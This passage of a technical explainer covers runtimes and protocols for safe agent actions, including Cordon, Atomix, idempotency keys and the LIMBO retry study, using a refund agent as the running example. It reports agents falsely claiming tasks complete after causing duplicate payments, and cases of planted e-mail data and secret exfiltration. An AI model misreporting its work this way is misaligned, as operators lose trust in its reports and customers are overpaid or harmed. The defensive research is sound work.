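| Saga for each customer, with compensation | $550, if customer 23 returns the money | 22 | 18 customers |
| Saga for the whole job, with compensation | $0, if all 23 customers return the money | 0 | 40 customers |
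| Outbox, crash before the commit for customer 23 | $550 | 22 | 18 customers |
| Outbox, crash just after the payment to customer 23 | $575 | 23 | 17 customers and one entry that looks unsent |

Without a transaction, the next run searches for unrefunded double charges and finds customer 23 again. The customer receives $50, and the company pays out $1,025 in total.

With a saga, the runtime logs each completed step, so it can detect that the payment went through but the database update didn't. Retrying the update to complete the saga makes more sense than asking customer 23 to return the $25, since the company owed it. A single saga for the whole job can do even more harm, because its compensations would reverse 22 correct refunds and contradict 22 confirmation e-mails.

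The order of the steps also matters. If the agent updates the database before it pays and the payment then fails, the company only has to correct its own records.

The sender can read an outbox entry only after the database has committed it, so a payment can't precede its record. But the sender can crash after paying and before marking the entry as done. The invoice and ledger are then correct, but the outbox entry still looks unsent. The sender must be able to repeat the request without paying twice, which an idempotency key allows.

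### Earlier systems for agents

Researchers have adapted these methods for agents. Mohammadi and colleagues write that GoEX, a 2024 runtime, offers undo and damage confinement for tools that support them. SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies compensation to multi-agent planning. A different risk is that an agent restored from a checkpoint will repeat actions that already took effect. *Can You Undo It?* explains that ACRFence records irreversible effects to restrict such retries.

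Most agent systems offer nothing of this kind. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it classified expose any rollback mechanism.

### How Cordon commits a task

*Cordon* treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, which may extend over many model calls and retries. The runtime sends every tool call through Cordon before the tool runs. The protocol has three phases:

1. Prepare: Cordon makes file changes in a private copy and puts external actions in an outbox. An outbox entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results behind it, its approval status, an idempotency key and whether Cordon has sent it.
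2. Validate: Cordon checks the changes, the pending actions and their origins together.
3. Commit or abort: if the transaction is valid, Cordon copies the approved changes into the real folder and releases the approved actions. Otherwise, it discards the changes, cancels the pending actions and closes the audit record.

The condition for a commit is:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

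*T* is the transaction, *E* its external actions, and *W* and *D* its local writes and deletions. Cordon can commit only if the transaction is valid, the external actions are still pending and the local changes can still be undone. *C*ₜ is the set of constraints at commit time *t*, which are the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. If the operator withdraws permission for payments during the run, a payment that the agent prepared earlier no longer meets them.

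Cordon can roll back only changes that go through its own private copy. If a tool changes data in another way, Cordon either blocks it or records that it acted outside the copy. The refund company could use Cordon for the spreadsheet, but would still need a database branch or a compensating action for the invoices.

### Lineage: where a value came from

A check on individual calls can miss a harmful combination. For example, an agent's call to pay $25 to a bank account is identical whether the account number came from the company's records or from a planted e-mail.

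*Cordon* expresses this with a function π that gives the part of a run's history *H* visible to a safeguard *M*:

*H* ≡ₘ *H′* ⇔ πₘ(*H*) = πₘ(*H′*)

If a harmful run and a harmless run look the same to the safeguard, it can't reliably stop one and allow the other.

Cordon therefore records lineage as a graph. It gives each tool result an identifier and adds a link when a later result, write or external action depends on it. The harmful refund would produce this path:

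complaint e-mail → extracted account number → payment

The paper's main example is an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message for a chat channel. Even if the summary omits the exact key, a path still leads from the secret to the message. One rule blocks any path from secret material to an unauthorised recipient. Another forbids using untrusted input to justify a sensitive local change unless the current constraints allow it.

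Cordon builds the graph while the tools run, so it doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its own actions. But a missing link could still let a planted account number through, and unnecessary links could block legitimate work, as with CaMeL's strict tracking. The evaluation counts how many risky tasks Cordon stopped, but it doesn't separately measure how often links are missing or unnecessary.

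### How Cordon recovers from a crash

Before it changes the real folder, *Cordon* saves a manifest that lists the planned changes, deletions and external actions. After a crash, recovery depends on the last state it recorded:

| Last recorded state | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| Prepared, with no sign that a command ran | Aborts the transaction |
| Executing, with partial records | Asks a person to review it |
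| Validating | Repeats the validation |
| Manifest saved, commit unfinished | Finishes the commit if the staged files and their targets are consistent, and otherwise rolls back |
| Committed, aborted or rolled back | Deals only with unfinished outbox actions |

Cordon requests a review when a command has only partly executed, because it can't prove how far the command got. For the same reason, it doesn't resend an external action unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Without that evidence, the action goes to audit or compensation.

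In 15 trials with fixed sequences of commands, a rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. The task could continue correctly after every rollback, but never after Git's ordinary restore and reset commands.

### Cordon's results on 45 risky tasks

*Cordon* was tested on 45 workflows, including office work, customer support, coding and incident response, with an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each workflow contained one of five risks: a sensitive write, a sensitive write hidden inside a command, an external action containing a secret, a command that sends out material derived from a secret, or the deletion of many files.

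Without safeguards, the agent committed the risky action in all 45 tasks. Cordon intercepted all 45 before commit. The researchers also wrote adapters that imitate existing defences, such as prompt guards, sandboxes and output filters. The adapters stopped 14 actions before commit, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26.

In one case, the agent ran a helper command that looked routine, but the staged change showed that it would append data to a configuration file for SSH, a program for remote logins. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder, but Cordon stopped it because the number of deletions exceeded a limit.

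The comparison favours Cordon because the researchers built the tasks and adapters, and Cordon's own rules define what counts as a violation. The 14 is a total over nine categories of defence, each with five tasks, so it isn't the score of any one product or of several defences working together. The result shows that Cordon can enforce its rules on problems it was designed to catch, but it is much weaker evidence of how Cordon would handle an attack or mistake that its designers didn't anticipate.

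The agent could still do ordinary tasks with Cordon, which matters because a system that rejected everything would also score 45 out of 45. On a subset of τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 100% both with and without Cordon.

The paper also reports that Cordon reduced average task time by 24.6% to 27.9%, but this leaves out the time spent waiting for approval. With that time included, the picture changes:

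| Setting | Average time | Change | Model calls in all 45 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.55 s | – | 162 |
| Cordon, all flagged actions approved | 31.35 s | +22.7% | 119 |
| Cordon, flagged actions rejected | 23.64 s | −7.5% | 125 |
| Cordon, mixed decisions | 31.12 s | +21.8% | 127 |

The researchers attribute the savings to stopping long unsafe runs before they make more model calls. This doesn't explain the approve-all setting, which had the fewest calls. Ending a task early because the software rejected it also isn't a useful speedup. All the timed tasks contained a risk, so an operator who processes legitimate refunds has no reason to expect a saving and should allow for the time the transaction control itself takes, which was 22% to 23% of the measured time without approval waits.

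### Atomix's steps: open, seal, commit, abort

Atomix usually groups fewer steps than Cordon. A transaction for one customer's refund in the system by Mohammadi and colleagues would go like this:

1. Open: the runtime starts a transaction. The adapters record which data each tool call reads or changes. The invoice and ledger updates run immediately, because the company can reverse them, while the payment and the e-mail wait.
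2. Seal: once every tool call has returned or been cancelled, the runtime closes the transaction to new reads and writes. If the agent tries to add another, the runtime aborts.
3. Commit: the runtime waits for earlier conflicting work to finish and checks that the data the agent read hasn't changed. It then runs any further check the operator has installed. If everything passes, it releases the payment and the e-mail and treats the database changes as final.
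4. Abort: if a step fails, the runtime discards the held calls and compensates for the completed ones in reverse order.

Sealing a group prevents the runtime from committing it while the agent is still adding to it. Without sealing, the runtime could pay a customer before the agent had added the ledger line. The runtime makes these decisions, and the model only chooses the tool calls.

Atomix's reversible writes are visible before the commit, unlike Cordon's private file changes. A finance report could therefore include a refund that the runtime later reverses. In this respect, Atomix is more like a saga with an outbox than a database transaction.

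After an abort, the agent also needs to know that its writes did not take effect, because its conversation may still include the message that the ledger update succeeded. Atomix gives the agent the transaction's final outcome. Sun and colleagues' design for data-analysis agents goes further and keeps failed attempts out of both the saved files and the agent's memory, so that the next attempt doesn't rely on them.

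### Atomix with failing tools

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks in τ-bench, using GPT-4.1. They made individual tool calls fail at random. A call could fail before it took effect, take effect but return an error, time out, or arrive twice. Compensations could fail too. A run counted as a clean success only if it completed the task with no leftover changes, duplicates or unresolved compensations.

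The last column of this table adds the other methods' results in the earlier test with 500 invalid e-mails:

| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls failing | Clean success, 30% failing | Invalid e-mails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay: restore a saved state and repeat the later steps | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga: compensate for completed steps | 37% | 7% | 400 |
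| Try-confirm-cancel: make a reservation, then confirm or cancel it | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Locking, logging and rollback | 33% | 3% | 0 |
| No transaction | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Each percentage is based on 30 tasks. At the higher fault rate, Atomix completed 17 cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 16, which is a statistical tie. The researchers repeated the comparison with 114 runs at a 10% fault rate, and the two were still statistically tied, at 58.8% for Atomix and 53.5% for checkpoint replay. Two methods not shown in the table completed 3% and 7% of tasks cleanly at the higher fault rate.

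A 30% chance of failure on every call is far higher than in most working systems, and the researchers describe it as a stress setting. The pattern of faults also matters. When faults came in bursts of three, at an average rate of about 12%, Atomix reached 67%, compared with 60% for the agent without transactions and 43% for the saga. A company whose payment service occasionally fails for a minute may therefore benefit less from Atomix than the main result suggests. The researchers also tested Atomix against their own versions of the alternatives, not complete commercial products.

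Atomix helped most with calls that took effect and then returned an error. When these were the only faults, injected at a 10% rate, it achieved 63% clean success, against 30% without transactions. When the only faults were duplicate deliveries, it achieved 67% and the agent without transactions 73%, a small difference for 30 tasks. No method can repair the model's own errors, and Atomix succeeded in 6 of 10 tasks when no faults were injected.

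The methods differed more clearly in the e-mail test. The saga had often sent the message before the failure and could not recall it. Checkpoint replay sent invalid messages after tool failures and timeouts. Try-confirm-cancel and the method with locking, logging and rollback matched Atomix's perfect result, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, respectively, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix's result also depends on the correct effect class.

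In a combined test with four agents and a 30% fault rate, 65% of runs under Atomix had no broken rules, outdated writes, invalid confirmations or duplicates. The figure was 25% for checkpoint replay and 62% to 63% for three other methods, including try-confirm-cancel. This is stronger evidence for holding back irreversible actions than for choosing Atomix over every alternative.

### Choosing the size of a transaction

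Mohammadi and colleagues recommend limiting each transaction to the smallest unit of the agent's intent whose changes must take effect together to satisfy one rule. In the refund task, the rule could be that every refunded invoice has one ledger line, one payment and one confirmation, which suggests using one transaction for each customer.

A transaction that covers a single tool call is too small, because the invoice could change without the payment. One that covers the whole job is usually too large, because if one customer's bank account has closed, the other 39 customers shouldn't have to wait or return their money. A longer transaction also gives clerks and other programs more time to change the data the agent has read.

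Checks, however, can work better when they cover a whole task instead of a single transaction. Suppose a planted instruction makes the agent refund hundreds of customers who were never charged twice. If it refunds one customer per transaction, each transaction looks normal. Cordon's limit on deletions works because it counts all the deletions in a task. The refund company can likewise commit one customer at a time but stop the job if the total exceeds 40 refunds or $1,000.

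Atomix could also hold all 40 payments until the agent has prepared every refund, which would let a person check the full list. But this wouldn't make the payments atomic, because Atomix releases held actions one after another. The payment service could accept 22 and then stop responding. In that case, the runtime retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went out. Even one customer's refund has two held actions, a payment and an e-mail, so the payment can succeed and the e-mail fail. Sending the payment first is safer, because a missing confirmation is easier to correct than a false one.

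### When compensation fails

A compensation is another write, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it has its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The refund company's row-level rule, for example, lets the agent's login set an invoice only to "refunded", so the same login can't restore the status "paid". The runtime needs to run the compensation under a separate login that the agent can't use.

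The compensation also has to check whether the invoice still has the status the agent gave it. If a clerk has changed the status since then, restoring the old one would erase the clerk's work. Compensation can also fail for reasons outside the company's control, such as a customer refusing to return a duplicate payment.

The runtime can't always fix these cases, but it can report them accurately. Atomix labels an action "unresolved" if its compensation fails, "leaked" if an irreversible action ran before the abort, and "partial-commit" if only some of the held actions succeeded. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at a 30% rate, 43 of 600 transactions left unwanted changes behind, and the runtime labelled every transaction correctly. In a comparison run without these labels, the runtime wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean.

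Before the first run, an operator has to decide who will receive the list of cases in which compensation failed. Each entry should give the customer, the invoice, the steps that took effect and the compensation that failed, so that a clerk can look up the payment and correct the records. If the runtime only reports that a job has failed, someone may start it again and pay customers twice.

### A wrong transaction can still commit

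Suppose the agent misreads the complaint from customer 3117 and chooses invoice 9127 instead of 9302. It marks invoice 9127 as refunded, adds a ledger line, pays $25 and sends the confirmation. All four records agree, so a transaction commits them. The transaction may make the mistake harder to find, because the payment matches the ledger.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured this limitation. They gave Atomix 22 invalid changes that were otherwise complete, and it committed all 22. When they added a check before the commit, it committed none. The check has to contain the missing rule. For the refund, the check could run the same separate query of the billing records that the reviewer of an isolated copy uses.

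Cordon has the same limit. Its lineage could show that the number 9127 came from the company's own database, but not that 9127 is the invoice the customer complained about.

### Testing with forced failures

An operator can test the whole arrangement on a copy of the database with a dummy payment service and a dummy mail server. A script runs the 40 refunds and stops the runtime at a different point for customer 23 each time:

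1. Before the database commit.
2. After the database commit and before the payment.
3. After the payment and before the runtime records it.
4. After the payment and before the e-mail.

The operator restarts the runtime after each stop and lets it finish recovering. The script then compares the refunded invoices, ledger lines, payments and e-mails by invoice number. Each invoice should appear exactly once in each of the four lists or in none of them. Any exception should be on the runtime's list of unresolved cases.

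The operator also has to make a compensation fail, for example by removing its login's permission to change invoices. The run should then report the affected invoice as unresolved. Finally, the script gives the agent one wrong but valid invoice number. If that refund goes through, the transaction is working as designed, but the check before the commit is missing or too weak.

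## Making retries safe with idempotency keys

If a refund request times out, retrying it can pay the customer twice, while giving up can leave the customer unpaid. The refund has to happen exactly once. The Amazon Web Services guideline *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that acting at most once or at least once is relatively simple, but acting exactly once is harder.

### One refund, four outcomes

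Suppose the agent asks the payment service to refund $25 to customer 3117, and the connection times out. The request may never have reached the service, the service may have sent the refund but its reply was lost, or the service may still be processing it. Even without a timeout, the network may deliver the request twice while the agent receives an ordinary confirmation.

The table shows how much the customer ends up with:

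| What happened | What the agent receives | Never retry | Retry immediately | Check, then retry if no payment shows | Same key on every request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | Timeout | $0 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Executed, reply lost | Timeout | $25 | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Still in progress | Timeout | $25 | $50 | $50 | $25 |
| Delivered twice | Confirmation | $50 | $50 | $50 | $25 |

The last column assumes that the runtime repeats the request until it gets a reply. The check relies on an up-to-date list of payments. If the list lags, a lost reply can also lead to a $50 refund.

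An immediate retry gives the right result if the request never ran, but the agent can't know whether it ran. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of retry decisions, therefore scores the decision separately from its result. It counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the original request had no effect and can't have one later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect.

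### How a service handles a key

*Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* describes a service that stores keys in a database table. A refund would work like this:

1. The runtime generates a key and sends it with the request.
2. The service looks for the key in its table. If the key is new, the service adds a row with the key, the client's account and the request's parameters, and locks the row.
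3. The service makes the payment, saves its reply in the row and unlocks it.
4. If the request arrives again, the service finds the row and returns the saved reply without paying again.

The table allows only one row for each combination of account and key, so two copies of a request that arrive together can't both start a payment. The service also records each stage it completes. If it crashes partway through, a retry continues from the last recorded stage.

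*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes common rules for idempotency keys in web services. It is still a draft, but many payment companies already offer something similar.

| Request | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| New key | Process the request normally |
| Repeat after the original has finished | Return a reply consistent with the completed request |
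| Repeat while the original is still running | Return error 409, so the client can try again later |
| Same key with different parameters | Return error 422 |
| No key where the service requires one | Return error 400 |

Rejecting changed parameters prevents a saved reply that could mislead the agent. Without this check, if the agent requested a $25 refund and then reused the same key to request $20, the old confirmation would seem to confirm a $20 refund.

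Services also differ in how long they keep keys. Chargebee, a billing company, keeps them for 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*), while Amazon Pay stores them indefinitely. In the first version of its interface, Stripe, a large payment company, may remove keys after 24 hours and treats any later use as a new request (*Idempotent requests*). If a refund request times out on Friday and the runtime repeats it on Monday, the customer may be refunded twice, for a total of $50. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises clients to stop retrying after 24 hours and look up what happened. The second version of the interface has a 30-day window.

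A saved reply can also be an error. If a request to the first version ends with a server error (code 500), the payment may still have gone through, but repeating the request with the same key returns the same error. Retrying with a new key could cause a second payment, so the runtime has to look up the payment or pass the case to a person.

### The verify-before-retry wrapper

A runtime can also check whether a write took effect before it tries again. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool call, that combines such a check with a key:

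1. The wrapper sends the request with a key.
2. If the reply is a clear success or failure, the wrapper returns it to the agent.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, the wrapper waits briefly and then checks whether the intended result exists.
4. If the result exists, the wrapper reports success. If it doesn't, the wrapper sends the request again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, the wrapper waits and checks again.

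A developer has to write the check for each tool, and it must cover the whole intended result. For an invoice, the check confirms that the row exists and compares its invoice number and amount with the intended values, because a partial write may have left the amount blank.

The researchers ran 300 simulated tasks of two kinds with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one kind, the agent had to activate a customer account and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out and other faults also occurred, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% in the customer task and from 76% to 20% in the invoice task. At the lowest level, it reduced these shares from 20% and 32% to zero.

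The comparison may overstate the wrapper's benefit in practice, because the agent without it was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Each setting also had only 25 runs. In a separate comparison on the customer task, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper, with duplicates in about 20% of runs instead of 28%, so the check may account for most of the benefit.

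### LIMBO: twelve faults and nine models

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested a wider range of faults and stronger models. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, mail, a database and software deployment. The agents carried out twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. In most runs, one of twelve faults affected one of the agent's writes:

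- Four faults produced a timeout. The service never executed the request, executed it but lost the reply, executed it 90 seconds later, or executed it after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours.
- Two produced a server error, one before the write took effect and one after.
- One stopped a batch halfway.
- One delivered a request twice and returned a success message.
- Four produced clear errors that left no doubt about the outcome, such as a rate limit or an outage.

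LIMBO keeps its own record of every write that takes effect. It counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer did pay twice for a while. The study covers 25,930 episodes, each a run of one agent on one task, with nine models. The main experiment gave these duplicate rates:

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, executed but reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
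| Server error, but executed | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout, executed 90 seconds later | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so Li left it out of the averages.

The frontier models did well with lost replies because they usually checked before retrying. But checking can't reveal a request that is still in progress, and an agent has no reason to check after a success message. For faults that a check could resolve, model choice accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates. For delayed and double deliveries, model choice accounted for only 8%, while the tool's design, such as whether it accepted an idempotency key, accounted for 81%.

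All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a delayed request caused a duplicate. Nearly all were using services whose records were slow to update. For example, a sent e-mail could take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. If the original message went out 90 seconds after the request, it might not appear until 210 seconds after the request, so an agent that checked at two minutes would not find it and would send a second message.

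Duplicates were less common when an agent had no way to check a write (13%) than when it could check (28% to 31%). When they could not check, frontier agents usually asked the human operator.

Duplicate rates varied little by runtime, from 26% to 30% across a minimal runtime and three existing ones, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. But many client libraries automatically retry failed requests without informing the model, and when Li simulated this, the share of faulted episodes in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Operators should turn off automatic retries for any write that doesn't carry a key.

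In the main experiment, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. When Li made keys available for every non-idempotent write, four models used them in 98% of faulted episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the agent sent the original request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

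The wrapper's check helped much less here than in the earlier study. Li retested it on four models without idempotency keys. The share of episodes with every action done exactly once changed by at most one percentage point for three models and rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest. A more elaborate version, which told the agent that the wrapper would check before any retry, did some harm. GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help less often, and its duplicate rate after delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

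The agents rarely reported their duplicates. In 90% of the 1,279 episodes with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. The false reports in Advani's tests were about work the agent hadn't done, whereas the agents in LIMBO had done the work twice, so a reviewer who only checks that a refund exists won't notice the error.

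All these rates apply to episodes with a deliberate fault, so they don't show how often agents cause duplicates in ordinary work. The tasks also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults a check could resolve and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests.

### Why checking cannot guarantee a single execution

Li proves that no method based only on checking can solve the problem of delayed requests, however good the model is. The proof concerns a write that isn't idempotent and has no key. Suppose a method always completes a missing refund within time *T* of the timeout, and records lag by up to *λ*. If the original request executes after a delay *δ*, and

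*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

then the method pays twice. For example, let *T* be 10 minutes, *λ* 2 minutes and *δ* 13 minutes:

1. Suppose the service never executed the original request. The only way to complete the refund is to send another, so the method does this within 10 minutes.
2. Now suppose the original request will execute after 13 minutes. During the first 10 minutes, every check returns the same result as before, namely no payment.
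3. The method bases its decision only on what it can observe, so it sends another request in this case too.
4. The original request executes at 13 minutes, and the customer has $50.

A known time limit avoids this. If the service guarantees that every request finishes within 5 minutes, the runtime can wait 7 minutes (5 plus the lag of 2), check once and then retry safely. Not retrying also avoids duplicates, but it doesn't complete the missing refund.

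Li's other proposition is that reusing a key is enough if the service executes each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The runtime repeats the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation.

1. Every copy of the request has the same key, including delayed and double deliveries, so at most one takes effect.
2. The runtime continues until the service confirms the refund, so at least one takes effect.
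3. The refund therefore happens exactly once.

Real services don't always meet these conditions. If a key expires, the service may execute a retried request again, and if the service keeps returning a saved error, the agent never receives confirmation.

### Building a key from the business purpose

The key should identify the refund that the company intends to make. A simple way to do this is to combine the action with the number of the original charge:

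```
refund:ch_58213
```

The key stays the same if the runtime restarts or a second agent picks up the complaint. Stripe similarly suggests deriving keys from the ID of a business object, such as a shopping cart. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, lets developers choose which of each tool's input fields form the key, so they can leave out fields whose wording may change.

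Jena and colleagues recommend random keys because an attacker who guesses a key may be able to retrieve another client's saved reply. The company can combine the two approaches by generating one random key for each charge number. It stores both in the outbox, the table that holds pending payments, before the sender makes its first request. The table accepts each charge number only once, so the software can't create a second key for the same refund.

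### How keys fail

These keys look reasonable but produce wrong results:

| Key built from | First request | Later request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text of the request | Reason: "double charge" | Retry with the reason "charged twice" | The keys differ, and the customer receives $50 |
| The request and the minute it was sent | Sent at 12:00:58 | Retry at 12:01:03, after a restart | The keys differ, and the customer receives $50 |
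| The customer and the amount | $25 for one double charge | $25 for another double charge that day | The keys match, and the customer misses the second $25 |

A model often words a request differently when it retries, which changes any idempotency key calculated from the full text. A key based on the charge number stays the same, but many services reject a reused key if the request's parameters have changed. The runtime should therefore save the whole request and resend it unchanged.

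The wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues builds its key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, the request's contents and a time bucket (the interval in which the request falls). It reuses the key within one call. But if the software recalculates the key after a restart, two attempts five seconds apart can get different keys. A replacement agent with a new identifier would also get a different key.

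If a key is too broad, the service treats separate refunds as one. In the last row of the table, it responds to the second refund request with the saved confirmation for the first, so nothing looks wrong. Including the charge number in the key distinguishes the two refunds. If the company makes several partial refunds of one charge, the key also needs a number for each refund.

Adding an idempotency key only on the retry doesn't help, because the original request may still execute without one. In LIMBO, 68% of such retries after a delayed request caused a duplicate. Some services accept a key but ignore it, so the operator has to read the documentation and test that the key works.

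The runtime should choose the key, since a model can pick the wrong one. Liu and colleagues gave three models the correct key, a clear description of the rules and, in some prompts, an additional invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labelled "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra always chose correctly. The test covered only four software tasks, with the models' reasoning turned off.

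### Services without keys

If a service doesn't accept keys, the operator can sometimes use an operation that is safe to repeat. In LIMBO, an agent that asks for a full refund of a charge it has already refunded gets an error, and no more money moves. If the payment service works this way, the company can refund the extra $25 charge instead of sending a new $25 payment.

In the company's own database, a conditional write takes effect only if the data still has the expected value. This command takes $25 off a balance of $100:

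```
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 25
WHERE customer_id = 3117 AND balance = 100;
```

A repeat that finds a balance of $75 changes nothing. Repeating the request still isn't completely safe, because the balance could return to $100 before the repeat arrives.

A unique constraint is more reliable for new records. If the refund ledger allows each charge number only once, the database rejects a second line for the same refund, even if the original request arrives late. But the constraint protects only the ledger, so it can't stop an outside service from paying twice.

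For outside services, the runtime can wait before checking. Li compared this with keys for delayed requests:

| Method | Fixed delay of 90 seconds: exactly once | Random delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours: exactly once | Average time per episode with random delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | Not tested | – |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
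| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

The waiting times don't include the extra time for lagging records. Waiting worked very well when the delay was short and predictable, but when delays were random, even an hour wasn't always enough.

When the time limit is unknown, the safest option is to stop and ask a person. In LIMBO, agents that never repeated a delayed request caused duplicates in only 1% of 84 episodes. LIMBO's simulated operator could see what had really happened, but a clerk at the refund company may have to contact the payment service to find out. An example in the AWS documentation is similarly cautious and turns off retries for a payment step. Some payments may then be missing, so the company needs a list of unconfirmed refunds for a clerk to check.

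### Testing with injected faults

An operator can test retries with a dummy payment service that follows the real service's rules for keys and keeps its own list of payments. The operator runs the refund task and makes the dummy service produce these faults:

1. Drop the request before making the payment.
2. Make the payment and drop the reply.
3. Time out and make the payment 90 seconds later.
4. Deliver the request twice.
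5. Make the payment and return a server error.
6. Make the payment and drop the reply, then restart the runtime in the next minute so that it has to retry.
7. Make the payment and drop the reply, then delete the key before the runtime can retry.

The test also needs one customer with two genuine double charges of $25, to find out whether the keys merge separate refunds.

Afterwards, a script compares the dummy service's list of payments with the intended refunds by charge number. Each charge should have exactly one payment, so the customer with two double charges should have received two. For the deleted key, the runtime should look up the original payment or put the case on the list for staff. The script should count duplicates even if the agent reversed them, and compare the agent's final report with the list of payments.

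The operator then repeats the test with keys turned off. The double delivery should now cause a duplicate, and if it doesn't, the injected fault probably isn't working. The test also needs enough runs, because if the agent causes no duplicates in 40 independent attempts, the true duplicate rate could still be about 7%.

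## Preventing agents from overwriting each other's work

An idempotency key stops one request from taking effect twice, but it doesn't stop one agent's sensible request from overwriting another agent's change. This can happen whenever a value changes between an agent's read and its write. That gap lasts milliseconds in an ordinary program but may last minutes for an agent, because the model runs between the two steps.

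### A lost update

Suppose customer 3117 has $100 of store credit. The refund agent pays $25 of it into the customer's bank account, and a second agent, the credit agent, adds $10 to apologise for a late delivery. The credit should end at $85.

| Step | Refund agent | Credit agent | Credit in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $100 | | $100 |
| 2 | | Reads $100 | $100 |
| 3 | Writes $75 | | $75 |
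| 4 | | Writes $110 | $110 |

The customer now has $25 too much. If the writes had arrived in the opposite order, the credit would be $75, which is $10 too little. The database accepts both writes because each is valid on its own. It locks the row during each write, but the lock doesn't cover the time between an agent's read and its write.

For a simple sum, an agent can send the change instead of the result:

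```
UPDATE accounts SET credit = credit - 25 WHERE customer_id = 3117;
```

If both agents do this, the database calculates from the current value each time, and the credit ends at $85 whichever agent goes first. But much of what agents write, such as a rewritten paragraph or a decision to approve a refund, can't be expressed as adding to or subtracting from a number.

### A stale read of a different record

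Now suppose the refund agent can write only payment records and the credit agent only credit records, so they can't overwrite each other. The company compensates each double charge once, with either a payment or a credit. Customer 2054 has complained twice about the same charge, and each agent handles one complaint:

1. The refund agent reads the credit record, which shows $0.
2. The credit agent reads the payment record, which shows no payment.
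3. The refund agent pays $25.
4. The credit agent adds a $25 credit.

The customer receives $50. In step 4, the credit agent relies on out-of-date information about the payment. If either agent had finished before the other started, the second would have found the compensation and stopped. Database researchers call a result serialisable if running the same jobs one after another, in some order, could have produced it, so the $50 result is not serialisable.

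Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really problems of this kind. They cite a study in which misalignment between agents accounted for 36.9% of failures. That category is broader than stale reads, so the figure doesn't show how many failures would be prevented by better control of simultaneous writes.

### Locks, version numbers and other remedies

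With two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on each record before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it, and keeps all its locks until it commits. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same record, but while one holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can hold a lock on it. If both agents have read the $100, neither can write until the other releases its shared lock. This is a deadlock, and the database has to cancel one of the transactions. An agent that expects to write can avoid it by taking the exclusive lock before it reads. The credit agent then waits for the other agent to commit, reads $75 and writes $85.

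With version numbers, nobody waits. Each record has a number that goes up with every change, and a write succeeds only if the number is still the one the agent read:

```
UPDATE accounts SET credit = 110, version = 8
WHERE customer_id = 3117 AND version = 7;
```

If the refund agent has already raised the version to 8, this command changes no rows. The runtime must detect this and let the credit agent read the record again. Many web services offer the same check through a version label called an ETag. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) points out that an ETag protects only the record the agent is writing. To prevent the $50 result, the system must also check the version of every other record the agent relied on.

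A snapshot shows an agent all the data as it stood at one moment, while others continue to write. Databases that use snapshots commonly also reject a write if someone else has changed the same record since the snapshot, which prevents the lost update. They can still allow the $50 result, because the agents write different records. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027; released ahead of its journal volume in October 2026) gives an example from programming. One agent finds no references to a setting and deletes it, while another sees the setting and adds a reference to it, so the program breaks.

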